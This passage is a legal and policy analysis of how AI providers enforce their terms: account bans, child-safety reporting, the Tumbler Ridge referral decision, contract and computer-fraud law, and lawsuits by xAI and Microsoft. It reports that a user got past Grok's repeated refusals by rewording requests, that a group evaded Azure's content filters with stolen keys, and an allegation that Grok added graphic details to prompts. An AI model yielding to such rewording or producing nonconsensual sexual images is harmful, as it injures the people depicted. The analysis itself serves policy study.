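Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, but misuse may not have risen as much. Anthropic's total combines breaches of the usage policy with other breaches of the terms and sign-ups from unsupported countries, without a breakdown. It also counts accounts rather than people, and Anthropic has described a single reseller network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts and replaced each one it lost.

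Successful appeals rose about 25-fold, much faster than bans. Either Anthropic made more mistakes in 2026 or it became more willing to admit them. Only about one banned account in 30 led to an appeal, so there were probably far more wrongful bans than the 42,000 successful appeals. If the people who didn't appeal had been as likely to win as those who did, about 1.2 million bans would have been wrong. That is probably too high, because people who were wrongly banned have more reason to appeal than people running fake accounts. The true number could be almost anywhere between 42,000 and 1.2 million.

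Social media offers a rough comparison. According to the European Commission, platforms in the EU have reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed. Many of those decisions concerned single posts rather than whole accounts. Anthropic's lower rate could mean more accurate bans or less generous reviews. No AI Lockout, a campaign against wrongful bans, argues that people with a large public following can get a platform to look again, while others can only fill in a form. It wants every appeal to get a real review and a reason for the decision.

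OpenAI's figures are harder to use because its report for 2025 under the EU's Digital Services Act counts warnings as suspensions. When OpenAI takes several actions over one piece of content, the report also counts each one separately. The total is therefore higher than the number of accounts closed. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* warns against comparing the numbers directly with those of other services or periods.

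### Reports to child-protection bodies

US law requires companies to report apparent child sexual exploitation to the CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. The centre reviews each report and forwards it to the police. According to OpenAI, a report may contain the material itself and details of the user and the child.

Anthropic made 15,079 child-safety reports in the first half of 2026. Hash matching produced 12,614 of them, about 84%. A classifier that looks for images not yet in any database produced 2,018, and 193 concerned other matters such as grooming or an imminent risk to a child. Hash matching works well because possessing the image is already a crime, so the provider doesn't have to guess the user's purpose, as it does with most other misuse.

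OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports for the same period, more than eight times as many. OpenAI has more users, and counting practices also affect the totals. One image can lead to several reports, and a rise may reflect a change in a company's detection or reporting rules, as the news story *OpenAI’s child exploitation reports increased sharply this year* explains.

### When to tell the police

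OpenAI sets its own threshold for reporting threats of violence to the police. A school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, made that threshold a public issue. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed her mother and stepbrother, then five children and a teacher at a school, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier without telling the police, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported.

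An automated system flagged the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account in June 2025, and OpenAI's reviewers examined it. OpenAI later told the Canadian government that they had found no "credible and imminent planning", which its rules required for a referral to police. According to the law firm Edelson in *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, about a dozen employees had looked at the case and some wanted to contact the police, but the company's leaders decided against it. OpenAI banned the account, but found after the attack that she had used ChatGPT through a second one.

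The attack came eight months after the ban, so OpenAI may have correctly applied its rule, which requires imminent danger. Such a rule does not cover people who plan an attack slowly. Closing the account also does little to stop a person who can carry out the attack without a chatbot, and the provider can no longer see what that person is thinking.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", DW reported. OpenAI has since made its criteria for referring accounts to the police more flexible. It still looks for an imminent and credible risk, but no longer requires that a user discuss the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI says it would refer the same account today.

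Providers have good reasons not to refer everyone to the police. If a provider reported every case left after the second check in the example above, the police would receive 186 reports a day, and 100 of them would concern harmless people. OpenAI has argued that frequent referrals could distress young people when officers arrive unannounced. Some people, including those whom a conversation would have calmed, might also stop talking about violent thoughts if they expected a police visit.

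But these arguments apply mainly to automatic flags. In the Tumbler Ridge case, several people had already read the conversations, and the question was what to do when they disagreed. A company could refer a case whenever a set number of trained reviewers think it should, which would still spare the police most false alarms. It could also send reports to an intermediary with its own specialists, as American companies do with child abuse material. That would delay the response when an attack is imminent, so the most urgent cases would have to go straight to the police.

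Bruno (2026), a cybersecurity expert, argues in *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?* that reporting every disturbing conversation would threaten privacy and overwhelm the police. He also objects to a private threshold that nobody can examine, because the public could not tell whether the system works. For example, OpenAI's published figures show that governments made 28 emergency requests for user data in the first half of 2026, but not how many users OpenAI itself referred to the police. Bruno cautions against assuming that one report would have prevented the shooting.

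On 21 September 2026 British Columbia sued OpenAI in California, alleging that the company should have alerted the police. Survivors and families have also sued. The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, wants Canada's Criminal Code to make AI companies more accountable, but the federal justice minister's office replied that the code already applies to them as it does to other companies. OpenAI now has a direct contact at the national police's cybercrime centre, but the federal AI minister's office thought it too early to call the company's changes sufficient, according to Narcity's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*.

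The Canadian government's own proposal is Bill C-34, which was still before Parliament in late September. It would require chatbot companies to reduce the risk of harmful answers and to have protocols for conversations about suicide, self-harm or violence, according to CityNews' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026). They would also have to publish safety plans with evidence that their measures work, and a new commission would oversee them. The bill probably covers ChatGPT and Claude. The law firm Osler, in *When Does An AI Chatbot Assistant Become A Regulated Chatbot?*, found only one part of the definition uncertain, namely whether the system can simulate a lasting human-like relationship. That part is broad too, because it depends on what a system can do, not what its maker intended.

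The lawsuits could again discourage providers from monitoring their users, the problem that Javadi and colleagues described. OpenAI faces these claims partly because its monitoring found the account. If courts held providers liable only for dangers they had noticed, a company that didn't monitor would face less legal risk than one that did. A duty to look for serious risks, such as the one in Bill C-34, would remove much of that advantage.

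## Suing customers who break the terms

A lawsuit can do more than a ban because a court can order a user to pay damages or stay off the service, and can punish anyone who disobeys. Brundage and colleagues listed "clear legal recourse" among the benefits of central access. In the United States the natural claim is breach of contract, which is mostly a matter of state law. The provider has to prove that the user broke the terms and, with more difficulty, that the user agreed to them and that the breach caused the provider a loss.

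### Whether a click counts as agreement

US courts classify online terms by how users agree to them. In a clickwrap agreement, the user ticks a box or presses a button marked "I agree", and courts routinely enforce it. The law professor Mark Lemley wrote in 2006 that every court to consider clickwrap had found it enforceable, a line Newman and Sawicki quote in their study of AI terms. In a browsewrap agreement, the site only links to its terms at the foot of the page and treats every visitor as having agreed. Courts rarely enforce browsewrap unless the visitor knew of the terms. Many services use something in between, a sign-in wrap, in which a notice near the sign-up buttons tells users that they agree to the terms by continuing.

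A sign-in wrap binds a user who has not seen the terms only if the notice was reasonably conspicuous and the user then did something that clearly showed agreement. The Ninth Circuit (2026), the federal appeals court for California and other western states, explained in August that courts look at the design of the page and the context of the transaction. It held that the security company SimpliSafe had not displayed its terms clearly enough to bind people who bought its hardware.

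Two judges have refused to hold users to the terms of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX. In August 2026 a federal judge in San José, Beth Labson Freeman, refused to move a user's privacy lawsuit to Texas because neither Grok's sign-up page nor its chat page had formed a contract with him, the marketing news site PPC Land reported. In October a second judge, Noël Wise, adopted that reasoning and refused to send a dispute over subscription renewals to private arbitration, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Force SuperGrok Arbitration* (2026).

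Small differences in screen design decide these cases. PPC Land described a ruling in favour of the social network X. *Remember When the Ninth Circuit Rejected Classpass’ TOS Formation*, on Eric Goldman's blog, covered a ruling in favour of ClassPass, a fitness-booking company that had lost an earlier case over a different screen.

| Page | How the notice looked | Contract? |
|---|---|---|
| Grok, sign-up | Grey text at the bottom of a black screen, below four sign-up buttons, with links in white | No |
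| Grok, chat | Also at the bottom, far from the box where users type, with links not underlined | No |
| X | Blue links between the buttons | Yes |
| ClassPass, 2019 login | Bold, underlined blue link below the button the user pressed | Yes |

In all four cases a company was using its terms against a customer with a grievance, but the same test applies when the customer is a fraudster. If Grok's sign-up page formed no contract, its usage policy doesn't bind the people who abuse it either. A compulsory tick box would largely solve the problem, though fewer people would sign up. The providers' most enforceable contracts are probably those with vetted customers, who fill in an application and accept extra conditions. These customers are also the least likely to misuse a model.

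A provider can also send a user a warning that links to the policy and ask for a click before the next request. A user who actually knows the terms can be bound by them even if the original notice was poor. *Putting GenAI on Notice* (Atkinson, 2025) argues that an AI company whose software copies a website, including the page of terms that forbids copying, has actual notice of those terms. The same reasoning could apply to a customer who uses an AI service through automated software.

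The provider must also show that the defendant is the person who clicked to accept the terms. According to Sandberg's *The Power of Clicking Continue* (2026), a California court that enforced the property website Redfin's terms in July 2026 relied partly on undisputed evidence of an account that closely matched the plaintiff's details. Customers who sue a company usually admit that they have an account, but someone accused of misuse has good reason to deny it, and a provider that holds only an email address may struggle to prove otherwise.

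### Whether the usage policy is part of the contract

Providers' terms of service incorporate the usage policy by reference. US courts generally accept this if the reference is clear and the user could easily find the policy, so a link in the terms should be enough.

Later changes to the terms are harder to enforce, because the provider must show that the user accepted the version in force at the time of the breach. KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* describes a proposed class action against xAI that depends partly on this question. The company argues that three plaintiffs who use X each twice pressed a "Got it" button on a notice of new terms and kept using their accounts. Their lawyers reply that xAI has produced no screenshot of either sign-up screen, and that one plaintiff joined in March 2009 under terms that did not bind users to future revisions. Eric Goldman,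 a law professor at Santa Clara University, told KQED that courts are inconsistent on the question. A fraudster with an old account could make the same argument against a recently added prohibition.

Courts tend to read an ambiguous clause against the company that drafted it. A provider could easily lose a case that depended on a vague term, such as Anthropic's ban on certain "conspiratorial narratives", but would have little trouble enforcing a ban on sexual images of children.

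### What the provider has lost

Damages for breach of contract are meant to put the injured party where it would have been if the other party had kept its promise. Suppose a fraudster uses a chatbot to cheat a pensioner out of $20,000, and the provider earns a few dollars in fees. The provider can claim only its own loss, not the pensioner's, and it must prove the amount with reasonable certainty and show that such a loss was foreseeable when the user signed up. It would probably have paid its investigators anyway, so their salaries are hard to claim. Abuse may also damage its reputation, but one user among thousands of abusers causes only a small part of that damage, and that part can't be measured.

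In California, a court can award a token sum when a breach caused no real loss. Such an award would confirm that the customer broke the terms but would do little to deter misuse. The amount at stake also affects where the provider can sue, since a contract dispute between citizens of different states belongs in federal court only if that amount exceeds $75,000.

Providers can try to solve the problem in advance through their terms. These might set a fixed payment for each breach, which courts enforce if it is a fair estimate of a loss that is hard to calculate, but not if it is a penalty. The terms might also include an indemnity, a promise by the user to cover the provider's costs if someone else sues over what the user did. An indemnity lets the provider recover the victim's loss from the user, but usually only once the victim has made a claim against the provider.

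The pensioner usually cannot sue on the contract, because she is not a party to it. US law makes an exception where the parties meant a contract to benefit a particular outsider, but companies often write terms that rule this out. She can sue the fraudster for fraud, but not for breaking the chatbot's usage policy, and the policy gives her no right to make the provider enforce it.

### When a court orders someone to stop

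An injunction does not depend on a sum of money. Under a test that the US Supreme Court set out in a 2006 patent case and that federal courts now apply widely, the party asking for a permanent injunction must show four things:

- it has suffered an irreparable injury;
- money would not be an adequate remedy;
- the order would be fair, given the hardship to each side;
- the order would not harm the public interest.

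A provider has a stronger case for an injunction, a court order barring someone from its service, than for damages. Harm to its reputation is hard to price, which is a reason to grant the order, and losing access to one chatbot does an abuser little harm that a court would want to prevent. The provider's best argument for needing an order when it can close the account itself is that some people come back under other names, and a person who defies a court order risks a fine or prison for contempt. But the order binds only the defendant and people who knowingly help them, so it does little against someone the provider cannot identify or who lives beyond the court's reach.

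Courts also issue injunctions against the companies. Courthouse News reported that a judge in California had issued one against X in a dispute with the media watchdog Media Matters over the clause in X's terms that sets where lawsuits take place.

### Consumers in Europe

A provider that sues a private individual in the European Union faces more obstacles. Under the EU's 1993 directive on unfair contract terms, a standard term does not bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance at the consumer's expense. The directive lists terms that may be unfair, including those the consumer had no real chance to read before agreeing, those that let a company change the contract without a valid reason stated in it, and those that demand disproportionately high compensation for a breach. Judges must consider whether a term is unfair even if the consumer does not raise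 it.

A company must also generally sue a consumer in the country where the consumer lives, and a clause choosing Texas or California law cannot take away the protections of that country's law. A French court would almost certainly uphold a ban on producing abuse images, but it might well reject a clause requiring a private user to pay all of an AI company's legal costs. Business customers have much less protection, so a European developer who breaks the terms is easier to sue than a European subscriber.

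### Henderson and Lemley's "mirage"

The most thorough critique of legal recourse came from Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Lemley, who made the 2006 remark on clickwrap. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2025), first circulated in December 2024, they observed that model creators had suspended accounts but that none had sought money or an injunction to enforce their terms. They thought the companies had good reason not to.

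Henderson and Lemley begin their argument with ownership. Licences for music or software work largely because the licensor holds a copyright and can forbid unlicensed copying. An AI model's answers have no human author in the usual sense, so under current US law the provider probably owns no copyright in them, and many providers disclaim ownership or assign it to the user. The model's weights might also fall outside copyright, because an automatic training procedure produces them and a court could treat them as purely functional. Henderson and Lemley doubt that the companies sell anything beyond access to the computers that produce the answers.

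Without copyright, a provider has to rely on contract, but federal copyright law can block its claim. The Copyright Act overrides state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright, and courts disagree on whether a contract can create such a right. In 1996 a federal appeals court in Chicago enforced a software licence that restricted the use of an uncopyrightable telephone directory, reasoning that a contract, unlike a copyright, binds only the people who make it. In 2022 the federal appeals court in New York rejected a contract claim by Genius, a website that publishes song lyrics, against Google for copying its transcriptions, because the claim was in substance about copying. Whether a provider can win may therefore depend on where it sues.

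Henderson and Lemley expected terms against competition to fare worst in court. A ban on using answers to train a rival model restricts the use of uncopyrightable text, much as copyright would, and it may also violate antitrust law. They thought bans on harmful uses would be easier to enforce, though the outcome was still uncertain. They expected the federal laws against hacking and breaking digital locks to be of limited help.

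They also argued that many of these terms should be unenforceable, because enforcing them would discourage honest research, restrict competition and give companies something like a copyright in material that nobody should own. They conceded that model creators would then have even fewer tools against misuse, but wanted legislatures to decide which uses of AI are unlawful. They warned policymakers not to rely on the terms before a court has tested them. California's AI Transparency Act already relies on such terms. In 2024 Meta also cited its acceptable use policy when a US government agency asked about the risks of open models.

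The copyright argument is strong against bans on training but weaker against bans on ordinary misuse of a hosted model. A customer who asks a chatbot for a phishing message is using the provider's computers, and a promise not to use them for fraud concerns the customer's conduct rather than the copying of text. A court could enforce that promise even if nobody owned the message. The provider would have more trouble enforcing its terms against someone who receives the output from the customer, because that person never agreed to them.

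Their preference for statutes also seems right for serious harm. A criminal law binds people whether or not they noticed a link to the terms, and the state can imprison offenders who can't pay damages. In 2025 Congress banned publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones. A provider can forbid a new kind of abuse within weeks, much faster than a legislature, but it can usually enforce the new rule by closing accounts instead of suing.

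### xAI against Terry Harwood

On 14 July 2026 xAI sued one of its users, Terry Harwood, in a federal court in Texas. *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026) described it as apparently the first case an AI company had brought against a user over what the company's own system produced. Microsoft had already sued people who got into its AI service with stolen credentials, but Harwood was an ordinary account holder.

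xAI alleges that between 8 December 2025 and 18 February 2026 a 67-year-old man from South Carolina uploaded ordinary photographs of adults and children to two accounts and used Grok to turn them into sexual images, according to Engadget's *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*. Grok allegedly refused many times, but he kept rewording his requests until he got round the safeguards. He separately faces eight criminal charges of sexually exploiting minors. The reports of the lawsuit mention no conviction.

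xAI asks the court for four things. It wants a declaration that Harwood broke its terms, as Maruf, in *Elon Musk’s xAI sues user over allegedly creating child sexual abuse materials*, reported. It also wants unspecified damages and a permanent order barring him from Grok, according to Brittain (2026), in *Musk’s xAI sues Grok user over sexualized ‘deepfakes’*. Finally, it wants him to pay its legal costs if his alleged victims sue the company.

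If the allegations are true, the breach should be easy to prove, because xAI's terms expressly forbid sexualising children and undressing real people. xAI gives much less detail about its losses. In the passages quoted in Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material), it merely states that the breaches damaged it. Elsewhere it refers to legal risk and harm to its reputation. The claim therefore depends heavily on the indemnity, but Mike Masnick, the article's author, found no sign in July that any of Harwood's alleged victims had sued xAI.

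The indemnity may also cover less than it appears to. In the quoted passage, users agree to cover claims and legal fees arising from their use of the service, including harm from content they generate, but the passage does not mention xAI's own negligence. Since 1987 the Texas Supreme Court has refused to let a company pass on the cost of its own negligence unless the contract expressly provides for it. If Texas law governs, Harwood might owe nothing for the part of a victim's claim that rests on xAI's poor safeguards. xAI also cannot collect more than Harwood has.

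Harwood could also deny that he had a contract with xAI, if he signed up through the page that failed to create one in the two California cases. A Texas judge need not follow those rulings. But a judge who did might also lack jurisdiction over Harwood, a South Carolina resident, because xAI probably needs the clause in its terms to sue him in Texas.

In the complaint, xAI reports that in 2026 it had suspended 52,222 accounts and made 73,604 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, leading to at least 244 arrests, or about one for every 300 reports. *SpaceXAI Says Alleged Grok Child Porn Maker Must Indemnify It* (Brewer, 2026) reports that the company filed a similar suit in September against a Pennsylvania man, again seeking an indemnity. The two lawsuits amount to about one for every 26,000 suspended accounts. If each suit cost $50,000, suing the holder of every suspended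 account would cost $2.6 billion. A would-be abuser would have far more reason to fear arrest than a lawsuit from xAI.

By early December 2026 there was no reported ruling in the Harwood case. If Harwood does not defend it, xAI could win by default, and the judge would then accept the alleged facts without testing them. A contested ruling could settle whether Grok's terms bound him and whether he owes xAI money. It would not bind other courts, and a case about child abuse images would be a poor guide for cases against users who broke a vaguer rule by writing something lawful. Masnick worried about such users because a company can claim breach of terms even when the conduct is not a crime.

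### The victims' lawsuits

Several victims argue that xAI is responsible. In March 2026 the law firm Lieff Cabraser (2026) filed a class action for three people whose photographs Grok users had turned into child abuse images. The suit alleges that xAI knowingly designed and profited from a tool that could make such images, and refused to adopt standard safeguards. The case had expanded by July and also targets Stability AI, according to Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026). Techdirt quotes an allegation that in one case xAI reported only the original photograph to the national centre, and did not answer when police asked for the generated images and the user's internet address. If this is true, xAI withheld the records that make hosted access useful to investigators.

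In November, Oregon and Virginia sued as well. Oregon accuses the company of misleading consumers about Grok's safety (Silverman, 2026, *Elon Musk's SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*). The company replied that the people responsible had deliberately violated its terms and worked to get round its safeguards. It makes the same argument against Harwood, so its suit against him supports its defence in the other cases even if he never pays.

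The two positions are consistent only if the safeguards were reasonable. Grok's repeated refusals suggest that Harwood knew he was doing something forbidden, but also that rewording was enough to defeat the filter. Musk had joined in when users were editing pictures with Grok to put people in bikinis, and replied "perfect" to an edited picture of himself. A defendant could cite this to argue that xAI caused some of its own losses. In London, where the Labour politician Jess Asato is suing over sexualised images of her, xAI argues that it did not determine the content of users' prompts, according to Hindustan Times' *SpaceX's AI subsidiary rejects liability in UK lawmaker's lawsuit*. Asato replies that it rewrote users' requests and added graphic details.

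If a court found xAI liable to a victim, the company would then have a measurable loss it could try to recover from the user. But the judgment might rest on xAI's own negligence or on deliberate design choices in Grok, and courts are generally unwilling to let a company pass on the cost of deliberate wrongdoing. The Harwood case cannot decide these questions, because the victims are not parties to it and no ruling in it would bind them.

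xAI has also used its terms against people who say Grok harmed them. Ashley St. Clair, a commentator and the mother of one of Musk's children, sued in New York over sexual images of her that she says Grok generated. xAI then sued her in Texas for breaking the clause on where users may sue. A New York judge sent her own case to Texas in June. In October a Texas judge refused to dismiss xAI's suit, according to Clough (2026), in *Ashley St. Clair Can't Toss XAI Forum Clause Suit*. PPC Land reported that she had conceded seeing the terms, but by November she was arguing that she never signed the contract, according to Brewer (2026), in *Ashley St. Clair Says Summary Judgment Improper In XAI Suit*.

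The company did less well in the proposed class action that KQED described. In September a California judge declined to pause the case or move it to Texas, according to *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* (Konnath, 2026). One of the four plaintiffs is not alleged to use X, so it is hard to see how X's terms could bind that person.

### Terms that shift liability to users

Newman and Sawicki, who were mainly concerned with copyright, found indemnities like xAI's in nearly all the terms they studied. Users typically promise that they have the rights to whatever they submit and will not infringe anyone's copyright, and the provider can demand compensation if they break that promise, even unknowingly. A person who asks for a picture of a cartoon mouse could in principle have to pay the provider's legal fees. They call such users "copyright crumple zones", after the part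 of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. They also found that the terms do not protect ordinary users against infringement claims, despite well-known providers' public assurances.

Other clauses limit users' claims against providers. A substantial majority of the terms require users to bring disputes in the provider's home territory, exclude claims for negligence and cap damages. About 51% require private arbitration and 47% forbid class actions, compared with 66% and 65% in a broader study of online terms. Many of the arbitration clauses exempt intellectual property disputes, so providers can still take those to court.

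Newman and Sawicki do not expect clearer notices to help much, because few people read the terms however a company presents them. They want lawmakers to void certain one-sided terms. Because even void terms can scare users out of pursuing valid claims, Newman and Sawicki also propose penalties for companies that use such terms, especially those that combine several. Federal or state legislatures could act, and so could regulators.

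These reforms could also affect suits like the one against Harwood, because a law that voided every indemnity in consumer terms would remove the clause xAI relies on most. Lawmakers could avoid this by voiding indemnities for innocent mistakes and for the provider's own negligence, while keeping them for users who deliberately commit crimes. A provider could then still recover its costs from a proven abuser, but not from someone who unknowingly infringed a copyright.

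## Legal action against people who never accepted the terms

xAI could at least argue that Terry Harwood had agreed to its terms, because he had opened accounts. Someone who uses a stolen API key has agreed to nothing. The company that owns the key accepted the terms, and the thief never saw a sign-up page. To sue the thief for breach of contract, a provider would have to show that the thief learned of the terms some other way and accepted them by using the service. The contract does bind the victim, who promised to keep the key secret and may have broken that promise by leaving it in published code.

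Resellers are easier to sue if they opened the accounts themselves, because they accepted the provider's terms, including any ban on resale. Their customers dealt only with the reseller and may never have seen those terms. If the reseller used stolen keys, the theft victim may be the only party that has a contract with the provider.

In May 2026, Microsoft sued people who had allegedly opened more than 580 fraudulent Microsoft accounts to obtain certificates that make malware look trustworthy. Its claims included breach of contract, according to internetcases' *Computer Crime* (2026). Its suit against a network it calls Storm-2139, which allegedly used stolen keys, makes seven claims, none for breach of contract. Microsoft relied instead on computer-crime statutes and old rules of property law, which bind people whether or not they accepted any terms.

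### The Storm-2139 case

Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models, including the image generator DALL·E, through its cloud platform, Azure. In late July 2024 it discovered that someone was using customers' API keys to make prohibited images. Microsoft revoked a stolen key, but more soon appeared on an anonymous message board. According to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), a group had stolen keys from several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey, and had written software that let others make images at those customers' expense. The group allegedly produced thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities made without their consent.

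Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in the federal court for the Eastern District of Virginia on 19 December 2024, as CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that’s bypassing AI safety measures* reported. The case stayed secret until 10 January, presumably so that the defendants could not move their website first. On 27 February 2025 Microsoft amended the complaint to name four people, as Axios' *Microsoft identifies developers it says evaded AI guardrails* (2025) reported: Phát Phùng Tấn (Vietnam), Ricky Yuen (Hong Kong), Alan Krysiak (United Kingdom) and Arian Yadegarnia (Iran). Microsoft accuses them of building or supplying access to the tools.

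Other defendants, still unnamed, were end users. Three of them got into the service but do not seem to have made anything that broke Microsoft's rules. Microsoft sued them because most of its claims depend on entry without permission, not on what people did with the service.

### Computer fraud and the meaning of permission

The main US law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, is a criminal statute that also lets victims sue. Microsoft relies on a provision about people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation and cause damage and loss as a result. Microsoft must show a loss of at least $5,000 within one year.

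Most of this is easy to prove because the model runs on Microsoft's computers. Only customers with valid credentials may access those computers, so anyone who uses the model with a stolen key has accessed them without permission. To show loss, Microsoft cites months of work by its staff and outside lawyers, as well as the value of the service the group took. "Damage" is harder to prove, because the statute defines it as harm to the integrity or availability of data, a program or a system, and the service kept running. Microsoft could argue that the thieves used up capacity that its customers had paid for.

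Three rulings largely settle whether a customer who breaks the terms also commits computer fraud. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit ruled on Facebook's case against Power Ventures, whose website gathered a person's social media accounts in one place. Power accessed Facebook's computers with the consent of Facebook users. Facebook sent Power a letter telling it to stop and blocked its internet address, but Power switched addresses and continued. The court held that breaking a website's terms is not by itself computer fraud. Power was liable only for what it did after the letter, because Facebook had explicitly withdrawn permission. A lower court later ordered Power to pay about $80,000.

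The US Supreme Court narrowed the statute in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a car's number plate in a police database. He had a valid login but was allowed to use the database only for police work. The court held by six votes to three that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because the test was whether that part of the computer was open or closed to him, regardless of his motive. The majority feared that the government's broader reading would make criminals of millions of people, such as those who use a work computer for personal email. The court did not decide whether only technical barriers can close off part of a computer or whether a contract or written policy can too, so breaking terms may still be computer fraud in some cases.

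The third ruling concerned hiQ, a company that collected public LinkedIn profiles to help employers predict which staff might leave. LinkedIn told it to stop in 2017. In 2022, after *Van Buren*, the Ninth Circuit upheld a temporary order that let hiQ continue. The court reasoned that a web page anyone can open without logging in probably doesn't require permission to access, so a letter withdrawing permission has no effect. But the trial judge later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment against it.

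Applied to an AI service, these rulings suggest the following:

| Who uses the service | Permission | Computer fraud? |
|---|---|---|
| A subscriber who asks for something the usage policy forbids | Yes | Probably not |
| A banned user who returns under another name | Withdrawn | Probably |
| A contractor who borrows a customer's key | From the customer only | Uncertain, but more likely once the provider has told the contractor to stop |
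| A thief with a stolen key | None | Yes, if the provider can also prove the harm |
| A visitor to a chatbot that needs no login | Not required | Probably not |

A ban has legal value even if the user gets back in, because returning after clear notice that access has ended may be computer fraud. The provider must be able to prove that the user received the notice and that the same person opened the new account. Since 2022, federal prosecutors have had a policy of not charging people merely for breaking a website's terms, so a customer who only ignores a usage policy is unlikely to be charged under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

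The statute applies less clearly to a customer with a valid account who bypasses a content filter. A provider could argue that the filter is a gate inside the service, and the customer could reply that it controls which answers come back and does not close off any part of the computer. The Ninth Circuit's rulings also do not bind a judge in Virginia, though a thief's position is weak under any of them.

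### The digital-lock claims

Two of Microsoft's claims rest on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which forbids both bypassing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work and supplying tools designed mainly for that purpose. Microsoft must show that it owns a copyrighted work, that an effective technical measure controls access to it, and that the defendants bypassed that measure or supplied tools for doing so.

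Henderson and Lemley expected this law to be of limited help and doubted that copyright protects a model's answers or weights. Microsoft avoids the problem by claiming copyright in the ordinary software around the model, including the programs that route requests and filter content. People wrote that software, so the claim is much safer. The lock protecting it is the system that checks each request for a valid key. A developer that releases its weights has neither this lock nor the software between the user and the model.

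Microsoft's claim is weakest on whether using a stolen key counts as a "bypass". In 2004 a federal judge in New York held that a company using someone else's valid password had not circumvented anything, because it had used the password system in the normal way, though without the owner's permission. Other courts have disagreed. If the Virginia court followed the New York ruling, a stolen key would not be enough, and Microsoft would have to rely on its further allegation that the group defeated the content filters.

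These claims are attractive because Microsoft would not have to prove its losses. The statute sets damages of $200 to $2,500 per act, and Microsoft alleges at least 2,500 acts under each claim. For 2,500 acts, damages would be $500,000 to $6.25 million per claim, far more than a provider could usually prove for a broken usage policy.

### Trademark, racketeering and property claims

Microsoft's trademark claim is based on hidden data in the images that named Microsoft as their source. Microsoft must show that this label would probably mislead people about its connection with the images, or would tarnish a famous name. Hosting makes this claim possible because the provider's own computers add the label. The label was true, since Microsoft's service did make the images, so Microsoft has to argue that viewers would think it had approved them.

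The racketeering claim rests on a 1970 law against organised crime. Microsoft must show that the defendants ran a joint enterprise through a pattern of crimes listed in the law, at least two within ten years, and that this injured its business or property. Microsoft alleges wire fraud and fraud with access devices, which include account codes. Every request sent with a stolen key travels over a wire and leaves a dated record on Microsoft's computers, so the individual acts should be easy to prove.

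A pattern of racketeering is harder to prove, because the thefts Microsoft describes in most detail lasted only from July to September 2024. In 1989 the Supreme Court held that crimes over a few weeks or months are not enough unless they threaten to continue. Microsoft argues that the group would probably start again if it got more keys, and that it also attacked other AI providers. The evidence against Yuen mostly concerns what appear to be stolen Google credentials. Microsoft names him only in the racketeering claim and the claim about supplying tools, not in the claims about entering its computers.

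This law offers triple damages and legal fees, and it lets a company treat suppliers and users as one operation. In June 2026 Microsoft used it to pursue the people behind two separate malware tools that shared infrastructure, according to Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*.

The last two claims come from Virginia state law. Trespass to chattels means interfering with someone's movable property, here Microsoft's computers, without permission. In 1998 the same federal court in Virginia applied it to spammers who had burdened AOL's computers and damaged the internet company's goodwill. California's supreme court was stricter in 2003, when it rejected Intel's claim against a former employee whose mass emails had neither damaged nor slowed its system. A few thousand images are a tiny load for Azure, so Microsoft's choice of a Virginia court may help it. The claim would fail against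 someone running a model on their own machine.

Tortious interference law protects existing contracts from outsiders. Microsoft must show that it had contracts with the customers whose keys the group stole, that the defendants knew of these contracts, and that they deliberately disrupted them and caused a loss. Microsoft says that the thieves drained the customers' account balances. Virginia courts normally also require that the interference made someone break or end the contract, but Microsoft alleges in its complaint only that the interference made performance harder.

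The racketeering and trademark claims are probably the weakest of the seven, and computer fraud best fits the use of a stolen key. But pleading several claims takes little extra work, and one good claim is enough to get an order seizing a website.

### Suing people abroad

A court in Virginia does not automatically have authority over someone in Iran. Microsoft's main argument is that the group used website addresses ending in .org and .net, and that the organisations managing those endings are in Reston, Virginia. By that logic, anyone in the world who buys a .org address could be sued in Virginia. Microsoft also points out that the group stored its images on a computer in Virginia, which is a closer connection.

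If both arguments fail, Microsoft relies on a federal rule for foreign defendants whom no single state's courts can reach. The rule lets a judge count a defendant's contacts with the United States as a whole. This argument is stronger because the group allegedly stole from American customers and used several American companies' computers to do it.

The plaintiff must also notify the defendants, which is difficult if it does not know who they are. US judges can allow notice by email or on a website. *Amadey StealC*, Microsoft's notice to five unidentified defendants in the June 2026 malware case, states that the court may enter judgment by default if they do not respond. Microsoft often wins by default. In April 2021, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia granted it a default judgment and a permanent injunction against two unidentified people (*Order*, 2021). In September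 2021, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York did the same on five claims, including computer fraud and trademark (*Microsoft Corp. v. John Does 1-2*, 2021).

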